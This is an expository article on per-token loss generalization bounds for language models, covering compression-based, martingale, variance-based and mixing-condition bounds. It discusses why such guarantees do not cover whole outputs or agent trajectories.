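# Token-level loss guarantees and guarantees on whole outputs and agent trajectories

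## What is a per-token loss, and what does it mean to guarantee one?

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and returns a probability for every possible next token. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens of thousands. Developers train the model on a very large corpus, adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually come next get high probability, and they track progress by the average loss per token. Researchers can now use statistical learning theory to prove upper bounds on versions of this average. Most users care instead about whether a complete answer, a long conversation or an agent's run of actions contains a step that ruins it.

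### From next tokens to whole texts

A model gives probabilities for one token at a time. To get the probability of a whole text, one multiplies: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, write this chain rule for a prompt $p$ and a response $r$ of $L$ tokens as

$$P(r \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

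The factorization loses nothing. Every distribution over sequences has one, so a perfect next-token predictor would also be a perfect generator of whole texts.

The table shows the probabilities that a hypothetical model assigns to the three tokens of "rain fell softly" (invented figures, author's own arithmetic). The log loss of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in bits for base 2 and in nats for the natural logarithm.

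| Token | Probability given the tokens before it | Log loss (bits) | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 1/2 | 1 | 0.69 |
| fell | 1/4 | 2 | 1.39 |
| softly | 1/8 | 3 | 2.08 |
| Whole text | 1/64 | 6 | 4.16 |
| Average per token | | 2 | 1.39 |

Logarithms turn the product of token probabilities into a sum, so we can calculate a text's probability from its average loss and length. A text of three tokens at 2 bits each has probability $2^{-6}$, or 1/64. At the same average, a text of 1,000 tokens has probability $2^{-2000}$. Any particular long text is extremely improbable, so people quote the average loss instead.

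Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, put a typical training loss at around 2 nats per token. Uniform random guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 would give a loss of about 11 nats. A loss of 2 nats means that the model assigned the tokens that occurred a geometric mean probability of about one in seven (my calculation).

### The part of the loss that no model can remove

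Even a perfect predictor has a positive loss, because writers have choices. If $p$ is the true distribution of the next token in some context and $q$ is the model's, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\left[-\log q(w)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy, the unavoidable randomness of the data. The KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with $q$ when the data come from $p$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are the same. Its average over the positions in a corpus is the excess loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) applies the same split at every position, where the loss falls towards the entropy as training succeeds.

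Two examples show why it matters to split loss into entropy and excess. In a transcript of fair coin tosses, a model that gives heads and tails 1/2 each has a loss of 1 bit, all of it entropy. A model that gives heads 3/4 has an expected loss of 1.21 bits, of which 0.21 is excess (author's own arithmetic). *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) borrows the second example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A human reader is certain that "they" means the councilmen, so the entropy of the answer is zero. A model that gives each group 1/2 also has a loss of 1 bit, but all of it is excess, because the model has failed to understand the sentence.

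The log loss alone cannot tell the coin from the pronoun. Arora and Goyal point out that nobody can compute the excess loss from the corpus alone, since that requires knowing how uncertain a human would be at each word. What researchers have is an estimate by extrapolation. They fit a formula for the loss to training runs of many sizes and treat the constant left over at infinite size as the entropy. In the formula that Arora and Goyal quote, for the Chinchilla family of models, the loss in nats is

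$$L(N, D) = 1.61 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}},$$

with $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens this gives 1.86, of which 0.25, or 13 per cent, is excess (author's own arithmetic). The constants hold only for one architecture, training method and way of cutting text into tokens. Reading 1.61 as the entropy also assumes that ever larger models on ever more data would learn the language distribution perfectly. Still, the proportions explain something that otherwise looks odd, namely that small changes in total loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. Most of the total never moves.

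Finzi and colleagues divide the expected loss on new data a little differently, into three parts: the irreducible error, the gap between the irreducible error and the training loss, and the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. Generalization bounds concern the last part. The training loss needs no theorem because one can measure it.

### Scoring a text and writing one

The same model can be run in two ways, which differ in the context it receives. To score it on data, we feed it a real text and record the probability it gives to the actual next token at each position. The context always comes from the real text. In "rain fell softly", the model gave "fell" a probability of only 1/4, but it still receives "rain fell" as context when it predicts "softly". Training also works this way, and the procedure is usually called teacher forcing.

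A language model generates text by sampling a token from its distribution, appending it to the context, and sampling again. Each token becomes part of the input for every later one, so if the model samples "rain stopped", it must continue from those words. A sequence generated this way is called a rollout. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this dependence as a feedback loop that the training objective seemingly ignores.

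The model uses the same conditional probabilities in both modes but applies them to different contexts. If it matched the true distribution exactly, its rollouts would have the same distribution as real text and the distinction would not matter. For an imperfect model, a good score on real contexts does not determine how well it does on contexts it generated. Whether the resulting error grows with length is studied separately.

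### What counts as a trajectory

Rohatgi and colleagues use a definition of a trajectory from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act from records of an expert's behaviour. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one episode, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, where $a_h$ is the action taken in state $s_h$ and the horizon $H$ is the number of steps. The environment determines each next state, possibly at random. Text generation is a special case in which the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token appended.

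In a conversation, the user writes part of the context. We can still treat each token as a step, with the user's messages arriving between the model's turns, or we can count each whole reply as one step. *SeeUPO* (2026), which is about training agents by trial and error, describes both conventions. If each reply is one step, a single question and answer has a horizon of one.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by issuing search queries or running code. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) write an agent's trajectory as alternating observations and outputs, $(o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_T, a_T)$, each of them a string of tokens. The environment responds only to complete outputs. The model's contribution to the probability of a trajectory is again the product of the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, but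 the environment produces the tool results, and the model doesn't control their probabilities.

So the same run has more than one horizon, depending on whether a step is a turn or a token. An agent that takes eight turns of 500 tokens each has $H = 8$ or $H = 4{,}000$ (author's own arithmetic), so a figure for error per step is meaningless unless we know which kind of step it uses. Some evidence suggests that turns are the more informative unit. Ren and colleagues examined 2,048 runs of a search agent, about eight turns each, using a critic, which is a trained estimator of how well a run will end. In the median run, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variation in the critic's estimates. This result comes from training a single search agent, and the critic's estimates are not the true odds of success.

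Evaluators usually judge a trajectory as a whole. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), an agent's run receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end, based on tests of the environment's final state. A run could pass and still have done damage that no test covered.

### The form of a guarantee

A generalization bound is a theorem about the gap between the loss that one has measured and the loss that one should expect. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the drawing of the data, the expected loss is at most the measured loss plus a complexity term. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives the standard version for $m$ independent samples and a countable set of models:

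$$R(h) - \hat{R}(h) \le \Delta \sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{\delta \, P(h)}}{2m}}.$$

Here $h$ is a model, $\hat{R}(h)$ is its average loss on the samples, and $R(h)$ is its expected loss. $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. $P(h)$ is the model's prior, a weight chosen before seeing the data, and the weights of all possible models sum to at most 1. The right-hand side is the complexity term, and the logarithm in it is the sum of $\log 1/P(h)$ and $\log 1/\delta$.

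The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded quantities. For one model fixed in advance, the probability that the measured loss is more than $t$ below the expected loss is at most $\exp(-2mt^2/\Delta^2)$. But training picks the model after seeing the data, so the bound has to hold for all models at once. We therefore allow each model $h$ a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$. Setting the exponential equal to $\delta P(h)$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root above. These probabilities add up to at most $\delta$, so the bound holds for all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$.

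A poorly chosen prior makes the bound looser but still valid. The usual choice favours models with short descriptions. With that choice, $\log 1/P(h)$ is roughly the compressed size of the model in bits, times $\log 2$. A model that fits its data well and compresses to a small file therefore gets a strong guarantee, even if it has many parameters.

Two of the assumptions fail for language. Log loss has no upper limit, since a model can give almost no probability to a token that then occurs. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limit the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing, which keeps every token's probability above a floor. Tokens also depend on one another, so the paper treats whole documents as the samples.

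Documents are scarce, though, which makes the bound much looser. Suppose there are ten million of them, with a vocabulary of 50,000 and $\alpha = 0.1$, so that $\Delta$ is about 18.8 bits. A model that compresses to one million bits has a complexity term of 3.5 bits per token. Its bound can still be non-vacuous, meaning better than the 15.6 bits per token of random guessing. A model with seven billion parameters at 2 bits each has a complexity term of more than 400 bits per token (author's own arithmetic). Finzi and colleagues note that document-level bounds need compression by a factor of more than 100, which severely degrades the model. Later work uses martingales (running totals whose expected next change is zero) to count tokens as the samples instead. In Finzi and colleagues' typical case, the expected loss then exceeds the measured 2 nats by at most about 1.8 nats.

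### Two probabilities in one sentence

The $\delta$ in a bound is an upper limit on the probability that the bound is false, not the rate at which the model makes errors. Finzi and colleagues evaluate their bound with $\delta = 0.01$, which they call the failure probability. If many laboratories each drew a fresh dataset, trained a model and computed the bound, the inequality would be false for at most about one in a hundred of them.

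The probability that a model misbehaves, $q$, is taken over prompts and the model's random choices during a rollout. It is unrelated to $\delta$, so a certificate with $\delta$ of one in a billion can be true of a model that does something harmful in one conversation out of ten.

A tiny $\delta$ is not impressive either, because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. In the document example above, the one-million-bit model contributes about 693,000 to the numerator under the square root, while $\log 1/\delta$ contributes 4.6 when $\delta$ is one in a hundred and 20.7 when it is one in a billion. Changing $\delta$ from the first value to the second moves the bound by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit (author's own arithmetic). Token-level bounds use log loss on text. Limiting $q$ by the same formula would require a different loss, equal to 1 for a trajectory with a harmful step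 and 0 for any other, and independent trajectories to measure it on.

### Three gaps between a token bound and a safe trajectory

One difficulty is that a per-token guarantee may hold only for the contexts in the training data. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) bound the expected loss on next tokens sampled anew for those contexts. They state that the guarantee does not extend to different contexts. A rollout consists largely of different contexts, produced partly by the model and partly by users and tools.

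The average loss doesn't show which tokens the loss falls on. Probabilities of 1, 1 and 1/64 give the same 2 bits per token as the 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the table. In a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens, the size of the one used for the largest bounds of Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, one position in a million is 1.2 million positions. If the loss were 10 nats higher at each, the average would rise by 0.00001 nats (author's own arithmetic). Log loss also doesn't measure harm, so a misplaced comma and a deleted database can have the same loss.

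Finally, the bound applies to the average single prediction, while a trajectory has $H$ steps, all of which may need to be acceptable. Extending the bound to a whole trajectory requires further assumptions about how errors at different steps depend on each other, and about whether a wrong step is a recoverable error, which later steps can correct, or a catastrophic step, after which the trajectory cannot be acceptable.

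## How can dependent tokens be counted as separate samples?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to independent samples, but the tokens of a text depend on one another. Suppose every document in a corpus repeats a single word a thousand times. Ten such documents contain 10,000 tokens but only ten pieces of evidence about which words writers choose. If we put $m = 10{,}000$ into the inequality, the bound will be far too tight.

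### Documents as the samples

In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues avoided the problem of dependent tokens by treating each document as one sample, whose loss is the average log loss of its tokens. Documents that resemble each other can still be independent samples, because independence depends on the sampling method, not their content. The group also considered cutting the corpus into chunks as long as the model's context. Chunks can also be sampled independently, but the guarantee then applies to chunks of that particular corpus, not to new text from the same sources.

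Documents are much scarcer than tokens, so a non-vacuous bound requires a model that fits into a very small file. Lotfi and colleagues trained such models with a method called SubLoRA. Training starts from random weights, which anyone can regenerate from a short seed. It changes a large weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices, whose entries are computed from a much shorter list of trained numbers. The seed and that list specify the whole model. With this method, they obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including models with over 800 million parameters.

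In their 2024 follow-up paper, however, Lotfi and colleagues note that the document-level bounds were non-vacuous only for compressed variants of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that these variants produced ungrammatical text. The bounds were vacuous for models with enough trained parameters to write well.

### Subtracting what the context predicts

The 2024 paper counts tokens as samples by comparing each token's loss with its own conditional expectation instead of with one overall mean.

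Fix a model $h$. Let $\ell_i = -\log_2 p_h(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ be its loss on token $i$, where $x_{<i}$ is the text before that token. Let $e_i$ be the expected loss at the same position given $x_{<i}$. This is the average we would get by keeping the earlier text fixed and drawing the next token again and again from the true distribution. Nobody can compute $e_i$, since the true distribution is unknown, but the proof only needs it to exist. Define

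$$Z_i = e_i - \ell_i .$$

Suppose writers follow "rain" with "fell" or "stopped" equally often, and the model gives these words probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. The loss is 2 bits for "fell" and 0.42 bits for "stopped". Then $e_i$ is 1.21 bits, and $Z_i$ is $-0.79$ or $+0.79$ with equal probability (author's own arithmetic).

Given the earlier text, the expected value of $Z_i$ is zero however strongly the tokens depend on one another, because $e_i$ already includes the effect of that dependence. The running total $M_k = Z_1 + \dots + Z_k$ is therefore a martingale. In the corpus of repeated words, for example, the first token of a document determines the second, so $e_i$ equals $\ell_i$ and $Z_i$ is zero for that second token and for the other 998 repetitions.

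Azuma's inequality is the counterpart of Hoeffding's for martingales, and its proof shows why independence isn't necessary. For any $\lambda > 0$, Markov's inequality gives

$$P(M_m > mt) \le e^{-\lambda m t}\, \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\lambda M_m}\right].$$

If the $Z_i$ were independent, the expectation on the right would split into $m$ separate factors. For a martingale we remove the factors one at a time, starting from the end. Once we know $x_{<m}$, the total $M_{m-1}$ is fixed, and only $Z_m$ is still random. It has mean zero and lies in an interval of some width $\Delta$, so by a standard lemma the conditional expectation of $e^{\lambda Z_m}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2 \Delta^2 / 8}$. This holds for every possible earlier text. We can therefore take the factor out and repeat the step for $Z_{m-1}$, and so on down to $Z_1$. The expectation is then at most $e^{m \lambda^2 \Delta^2/8}$, and choosing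 $\lambda = 4t/\Delta^2$ gives

$$P\left(\tfrac{1}{m} M_m > t\right) \le e^{-2mt^2/\Delta^2}.$$

The expression is the same as for independent samples, except that $m$ is now the number of tokens. The argument doesn't use the independence of the documents either. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that future bounds could use both the independence between documents and the martingale structure within them.

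### Why the loss needs a ceiling

Azuma's inequality needs a finite $\Delta$, but log loss has no upper limit, so a sample can miss a large part of the expected loss. If a token occurs once in a billion positions and the model gives it probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, it adds one bit per token to the expected loss. A sample of 100 million tokens has a nine-in-ten chance of not containing that token, in which case the measured loss leaves out the extra bit (author's own arithmetic).

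The remedy is the same as in the document-level bounds, a small share $\alpha$ of uniform guessing. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the loss then lies in an interval of width

$$\Delta = \log_2\left(1 + \frac{(1-\alpha)V}{\alpha}\right).$$

The guarantee therefore covers the mixed model, not the original. A smaller $\alpha$ changes the predictions less but widens the interval. Lotfi and colleagues improved this trade-off by adding a network output that sets $\alpha$ separately for each position and tuning it to minimize the bound. The root mean square of the separate widths then replaces $\Delta$.

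### Covering every compressible model

So far $h$ has been a model fixed in advance. To cover a trained model, we allow each possible model a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$, exactly as for independent samples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m e_i \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \ell_i + \Delta\sqrt{\frac{\log \frac{1}{P(h)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2m}}.$$

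The left side is an average over the contexts in the data. On the right, $\log 1/P(h)$ is at most $C(h)\log 2 + 2\log C(h)$, where $C(h)$ is the size of the compressed model in bits. The term $2\log C(h)$ accounts for recording the compressed model's length.

Quantization reduces a model's file size by rounding its weights so that each takes only a few bits instead of the usual 16. Developers can quantize a model after ordinary training, so quantization doesn't restrict training the way SubLoRA does. Lotfi and colleagues took public versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 models with 2, 3 or 4 bits per weight, compressed them further with the program gzip, and used the resulting file size as $C(h)$.

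A model with 7 billion weights at 2 bits each takes up 14 billion bits, so $\log 1/P(h)$ is about 9.7 billion. With 1.2 trillion tokens, $2m$ is 2.4 trillion, and dividing by it gives 0.0040, whose square root is 0.064. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and 1 per cent mixing, the width $\Delta$ is 21.6 bits, so the complexity term is about 1.4 bits per token. Both $2 \log C(h)$ and $\log 1/\delta$ are too small to visibly change the result (author's own arithmetic).

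Measuring the loss on all 1.2 trillion tokens would take too much compute, so Lotfi and colleagues measured it on a random subsample and added a second, simpler term for the sampling error. With the same $\Delta$ and $\delta = 0.05$, a subsample of 10,000 positions would add about 0.26 bits, and one of 100,000 would add about 0.08 (author's own arithmetic). This term doesn't depend on the model's size, because the subsample is used only to estimate a single number for a model that is already fixed.

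### The published bounds

The table gives Lotfi and colleagues' bounds for models that they or others quantized after ordinary training. They evaluated GPT-2 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens, and the 2-bit versions of LLaMA 2 on the Amber dataset, which has 1.2 trillion tokens. The last column gives an upper bound on the expected share of positions at which the model's most probable token is wrong.

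| Model | Bound on log loss (bits per token) | Bound on error of first guess |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 7.61 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | 8.50 | 79.2% |
| GPT-2, 774 million | 10.47 | 89.5% |
| Random guessing, GPT-2 vocabulary | 15.62 | 99.99% |
| LLaMA 2, 7 billion | 4.28 | 47.5% |
| LLaMA 2, 13 billion | 4.51 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA 2, 70 billion | 6.39 | 58.3% |
| Random guessing, LLaMA 2 vocabulary | 14.97 | 99.99% |

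All of these bounds are non-vacuous. A loss of 4.28 bits corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 19 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 32,000 for random guessing (author's own arithmetic). The bounds also apply to models that people have used, rather than to models trained specially to obtain them.

Within each family the larger model has the worse bound, although larger LLaMA models have lower measured losses. The arithmetic above gives complexity terms of about 1.9 bits for 13 billion weights and 4.3 bits for 70 billion, so the larger file raises the bound by more than the better fit lowers it. This doesn't mean the 70-billion model predicts new tokens worse, because an upper bound can be loose, and this one is looser for larger files. The versions of LLaMA 2 that Meta fine-tuned for dialogue also have worse bounds, but Lotfi and colleagues think this is because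 fine-tuning for dialogue actually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Bounds this far above the measured loss might reflect only word frequencies. To test this, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, simple models that predict the next token from counts of what followed the last $k$ tokens. The bound for the chains was 11.3 bits with no context and 10.5 with one token of context, but it rose to 15.3 with two and 22.4 with four because the tables of counts grow quickly. For quantized GPT-2 models limited to the same context lengths, it was 13.9, 11.1, 9.0 and 7.9 bits, and it fell to 7.6 with a context of 1,024. So the bound does improve when a model captures patterns that span several tokens, though nearly all of the gain comes from the first four tokens of context.

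The token-level bounds also depended on how the model was compressed. GPT-2 models trained with SubLoRA had bounds of about 10.5 bits. Less severe methods, which restrict the weight matrices to structured forms with fewer free numbers, lowered the bounds to between 7.65 and 8.03 bits. With billions of samples, a larger file adds less to the bound, so the severe compression of SubLoRA, the tightest of the document-level methods, became a disadvantage.

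Quantization can erase some of what a model has learned. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 models were trained on number sequences, some produced by short formulas and others random. As the weights were rounded more coarsely, the models lost the random sequences much faster than the formulaic ones. A bound for a heavily quantized model therefore applies to a model that has probably forgotten many isolated facts.

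### Using the variance instead of the range

Azuma's inequality uses only the width of the range. In the worked example, this is 21.6 bits at every position, even in the middle of a common phrase, where the loss hardly varies. David Freedman's 1975 inequality instead uses the variance under the true distribution, which is unknown. Finzi and colleagues proved a version that uses only quantities computable from the data and the model.

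Their proof replaces the unknown mean $e_k$ by a number $Y_k$ that is available before token $k$ appears. They use the average loss the model would have if the token came from the model's own distribution. Suppose that the actual loss $\ell_k$, now in nats, never exceeds $Y_k$ by more than $\Delta$. For a fixed $t$ between 0 and $1/\Delta$, assign to each position the factor

$$F_k = \exp\big(t(e_k - \ell_k) - v(a_k)\big), \qquad a_k = t(Y_k - \ell_k), \qquad v(a) = a - \log(1+a).$$

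The factor simplifies to $e^{\mu}(1 + a_k)$ with $\mu = t(e_k - Y_k)$. Its expectation given the earlier text is $e^{\mu}(1-\mu)$, which is at most 1. The product of all the factors therefore starts at 1 and never increases in expectation. By Ville's inequality, the probability that such a product ever exceeds $1/\epsilon$ is at most $\epsilon$. Taking the logarithm and using $v(a) \le a^2/(1+a)$, we get

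$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k}(e_k - \ell_k) \le \frac{C}{t} + \frac{t\,\sigma^2}{1 - t\Delta}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{m}\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k (\ell_k - Y_k)^2 .$$

The best choice of $t$ makes the right side equal to $\Delta C + 2\sigma\sqrt{C}$. That choice depends on the data, while the proof requires $t$ to be fixed beforehand. So Finzi and colleagues apply the inequality to a whole grid of values at once and pay for this with a union bound. For the thousand values they use, the price is about 7 nats in total, spread over all $m$ tokens. A second union bound, over models, adds the compressed size. The final complexity $C$ is the size of the model in nats plus these small extras, divided by the number of tokens, and the gap between expected and measured loss is at most

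$$\Delta C + \Sigma\sqrt{C}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is at most $2\sigma$. Finzi and colleagues get a value about five times smaller by minimizing over the grid directly.

In the same notation, the Azuma bound is about $\Delta\sqrt{C/2}$. In the LLaMA example, $C$ is 0.008 and its square root is 0.09, eleven times larger. The newer bound multiplies the large number $\Delta$ by $C$ instead, and multiplies only $\Sigma$ by $\sqrt{C}$. $\Sigma$ is small when the loss stays close to the value expected from the model's own uncertainty. With ten times as much text for the same model, a term proportional to $C$ becomes ten times smaller, but a term proportional to $\sqrt{C}$ becomes only about three times smaller.

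### Four terms and the Pythia models

The complete theorem of Finzi and colleagues compares two versions of a model. On the left is the expected loss of the quantized and mixed version, and on the right the measured loss $\hat R_h$ of the original:

$$R_{sq} \le \hat R_h + C\log V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + (\hat R_q - \hat R_h).$$

With $N$ weights at $b$ bits each, $C$ is essentially $(N/m)\, b \log 2$. Finzi and colleagues assume 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. With 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is about 1/9, and the gap of 1.8 nats breaks down as follows.

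| Term | What it stands for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| $C \log V$ | complexity times the loss of random guessing | 1.22 |
| $\Sigma\sqrt{C}$ | variation of the loss | 0.03 |
| $\sqrt{2C}$ | cost of mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
| $\hat R_q - \hat R_h$ | loss added by rounding the weights | 0.10 |

The example assumes $\Sigma$ is about 0.1, but the paper's measured values are around 0.3 or higher, which would raise the total to 1.9 nats (my calculation).

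The mixing term still contains a square root, and Finzi and colleagues call it pessimistic. For very small $C$, it would become the largest of the four terms and undo part of the improvement. But the square root enters only in the last line of the proof, as a simplification of $(1+C)\log(1+C) - C\log C$, which shrinks almost in proportion to $C$ when $C$ is small. At $C = 1/9$, the unsimplified expression is modestly smaller, at 0.36 nats instead of 0.47. In the LLaMA example, it is 0.05 instead of 0.13 (author's own arithmetic).

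That example also shows how much using the variance helps. If $\Sigma$ were 0.3 nats, the first three terms of the published theorem would add up to 0.24 nats (0.34 bits), compared with 1.4 bits from Azuma's inequality (author's own arithmetic). This comparison is only indicative because nobody has reported $\Sigma$ for LLaMA 2 on the Amber dataset.

Finzi and colleagues tested the theorem on Pythia, an open family of models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Its developers have published the training data and many intermediate versions of each model. Finzi and colleagues picked the versions that had been trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, quantized them to 4 bits per weight, and computed the bound. They dropped the largest model because it didn't quantize properly, and they had to interpolate the values for the two smallest.

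The bound falls as the models grow, in parallel with the measured loss. The variation term also falls, since $\Sigma$ follows $0.27 + 8337\,N^{-0.54}$, which gives about 0.4 for a billion parameters and 0.3 for seven billion (author's own arithmetic). The rounding loss shrinks too, but together these two terms contribute only a fraction of a nat. At a fixed number of bits per weight and of tokens per parameter, $C$ and the two large terms are constant. The large terms are about 1.5 and 0.5 nats at 4 bits (author's own arithmetic), so most of the guaranteed gap on Pythia doesn't shrink with scale.

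For the gap to vanish, larger models would have to contain less information per training token. Finzi and colleagues argue that they do, using an estimate that doesn't depend on the number of weights. In this estimate, a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the corpus token by token, encoding each token with the current model, and both then train on it. At the end, the receiver has the corpus and the trained model, and the total length of the transmission equals the sum of the losses during training. Subtracting the length of the corpus when encoded with the finished model leaves an estimate of the information in the model, which is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

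On Pythia this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. If the trend continues, $C$ falls as models and datasets grow together. Within the range of Pythia, however, the estimate is larger than the plain file size, and it falls below it only at around 20 to 30 billion parameters. The amount subtracted is also an estimate of the shortest description of the corpus given the model, not a proven lower limit on it, so the difference isn't a strict upper bound on the model's information. This version is therefore evidence about a trend, while the file-size version is a theorem about a particular quantized model.

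### PAC-Bayes bounds for martingales

Before either group, Ben Chugg, Hongjian Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published a general method for combining martingales with generalization bounds in 2023, using the PAC-Bayes framework. A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a probability distribution over models, and this distribution can be chosen after seeing the data. The bound's complexity term is the KL divergence between that distribution and the prior. If the distribution puts all its weight on a single model $h$, the KL divergence is $\log 1/P(h)$, the same complexity term as in the compression bounds.

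Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that this collection includes bounds that, like their own, could be applied to tokens, and say their contribution is making such bounds practical for language models. Finzi and colleagues object that the bounds in the collection are not fully empirical, meaning that they can't be evaluated from data alone. The two remarks are compatible if the objection is to bounds that use the variance, because a bound of Azuma's type needs only the range, which the mixing fixes in advance.

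### Assuming that dependence fades

A different approach to dependent data assumes that tokens far apart are nearly independent. If that were true of tokens more than $k$ positions apart, a corpus of $m$ tokens would be worth roughly $m/k$ independent samples. Mixing conditions make the assumption precise. (The word has nothing to do with mixing in uniform guesses.)

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove a bound of this kind for pre-training. They measure error by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the true distribution give to any set of next tokens. For $m$ tokens, the expected error exceeds the error on the training sequence by at most

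$$2\,\lVert\Gamma\rVert \sqrt{\frac{B \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $B$ depends on the vocabulary, on a limit on the size of the last weight matrix, and on the smallest probability $c_0$ that any token has in any context. The matrix $\Gamma$ describes how strongly earlier parts of the data influence later ones. Its norm is 1 for independent data. For a Markov chain it reflects the mixing time, the number of steps after which the chain has practically forgotten where it started. Data with a norm of 1,000 would need a million times as many tokens as independent data for the same guarantee (author's own arithmetic).

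A mixing bound has the advantage that its expected error is an average over fresh text, including new contexts, so it has to assume that the data contain enough nearly independent contexts. The martingale proof holds every context fixed and redraws only the next token, so it doesn't need to assume that dependence on earlier tokens fades.

The assumptions are hard to check for language. Nobody knows $\lVert\Gamma\rVert$ for a text corpus, and a name on the first page of a novel can determine a token on the last. The theorem also requires $c_0$ to be positive, so every token must be possible after every context. Even the error on the training sequence can't be computed without the true probabilities.

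The theorem is also stated for a given model and has no term for the choice among models, which is the largest term in the compression bounds. A bound of this form holds for a model fixed before the data are drawn, but not automatically for one trained on those data, which might do well on the contexts it has seen and badly on others.

The theory is easier to test where the true probabilities are known. Zekri and colleagues also proved a version for a model that infers a Markov chain's transition probabilities from a sequence in its prompt. The error should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the sequence length divided by the mixing time. In experiments with randomly generated three-state chains, the errors of Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B fell with sequence length at close to the predicted rate, while those of the older Llama 2 models did not. Slowly mixing chains were harder to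 learn, as predicted.

The influence of the starting state fades quickly in three-state chains, but this is harder to prove for text. In the same paper, Zekri and colleagues show that a language model with a context of $K$ tokens is itself a Markov chain, whose states are all the texts that fit into its context. The prompt's influence on the generated text eventually fades. The guaranteed speed depends on the smallest probability of getting from one full context to another in $K$ steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 and a context of 4,096 tokens, that probability is below $10^{-18{,}000}$ (author's own arithmetic). The influence may fade much faster in real models, but the guarantee is useless for any text that a computer could produce.

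### Assuming a model of how documents arise

Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, go back to independent documents but make detailed assumptions about how each one comes about. In their statistical model of text, the probability that token $w$ comes next is proportional to

$$\exp\big(g(\text{last } r_1 \text{ tokens}) \cdot \phi_1(w) + f(\text{last } r_2 \text{ tokens}) \cdot \phi_2(w)\big).$$

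The functions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ turn tokens into vectors so that similar words lie close together. The function $g$ is the same for all documents and represents general features of the language. The function $f$ is drawn separately for each document and represents its topic. After "we ordered a" in a story about a bar, for instance, $g$ would favour nouns and $f$ would favour "beer". Both functions must be smooth, meaning that similar contexts lead to similar predictions.

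Dependence between tokens causes no trouble in training here, because Kong and colleagues train and test the model only on the last token of each document. With $n$ documents there are $n$ independent prediction problems. They consider the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and assume that training finds the weights with the lowest possible training loss. For documents of length $T$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the expected excess loss on a new document is then, up to constants and logarithms, at most

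$$\frac{V}{n} + n^{-\gamma_1} + T^{-\gamma_2} + V^{-\gamma_3},$$

with the exponents

$$\gamma_1 = \frac{1}{1 + d_1 r_1/(2 s_1)}, \qquad \gamma_2 = \frac{1}{1 + (d_2 - 1)\, r_2/(2 s_2)}, \qquad \gamma_3 = \frac{2 s_2}{d_2 - 1}.$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ measure the smoothness of $g$ and $f$, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the dimensions of the two kinds of vector. The first term of the bound is the error from learning the vectors, the second is the error from learning $g$, and the third is the error from inferring the document's topic from its text. The last term arises because tokens are separate points rather than a continuum.

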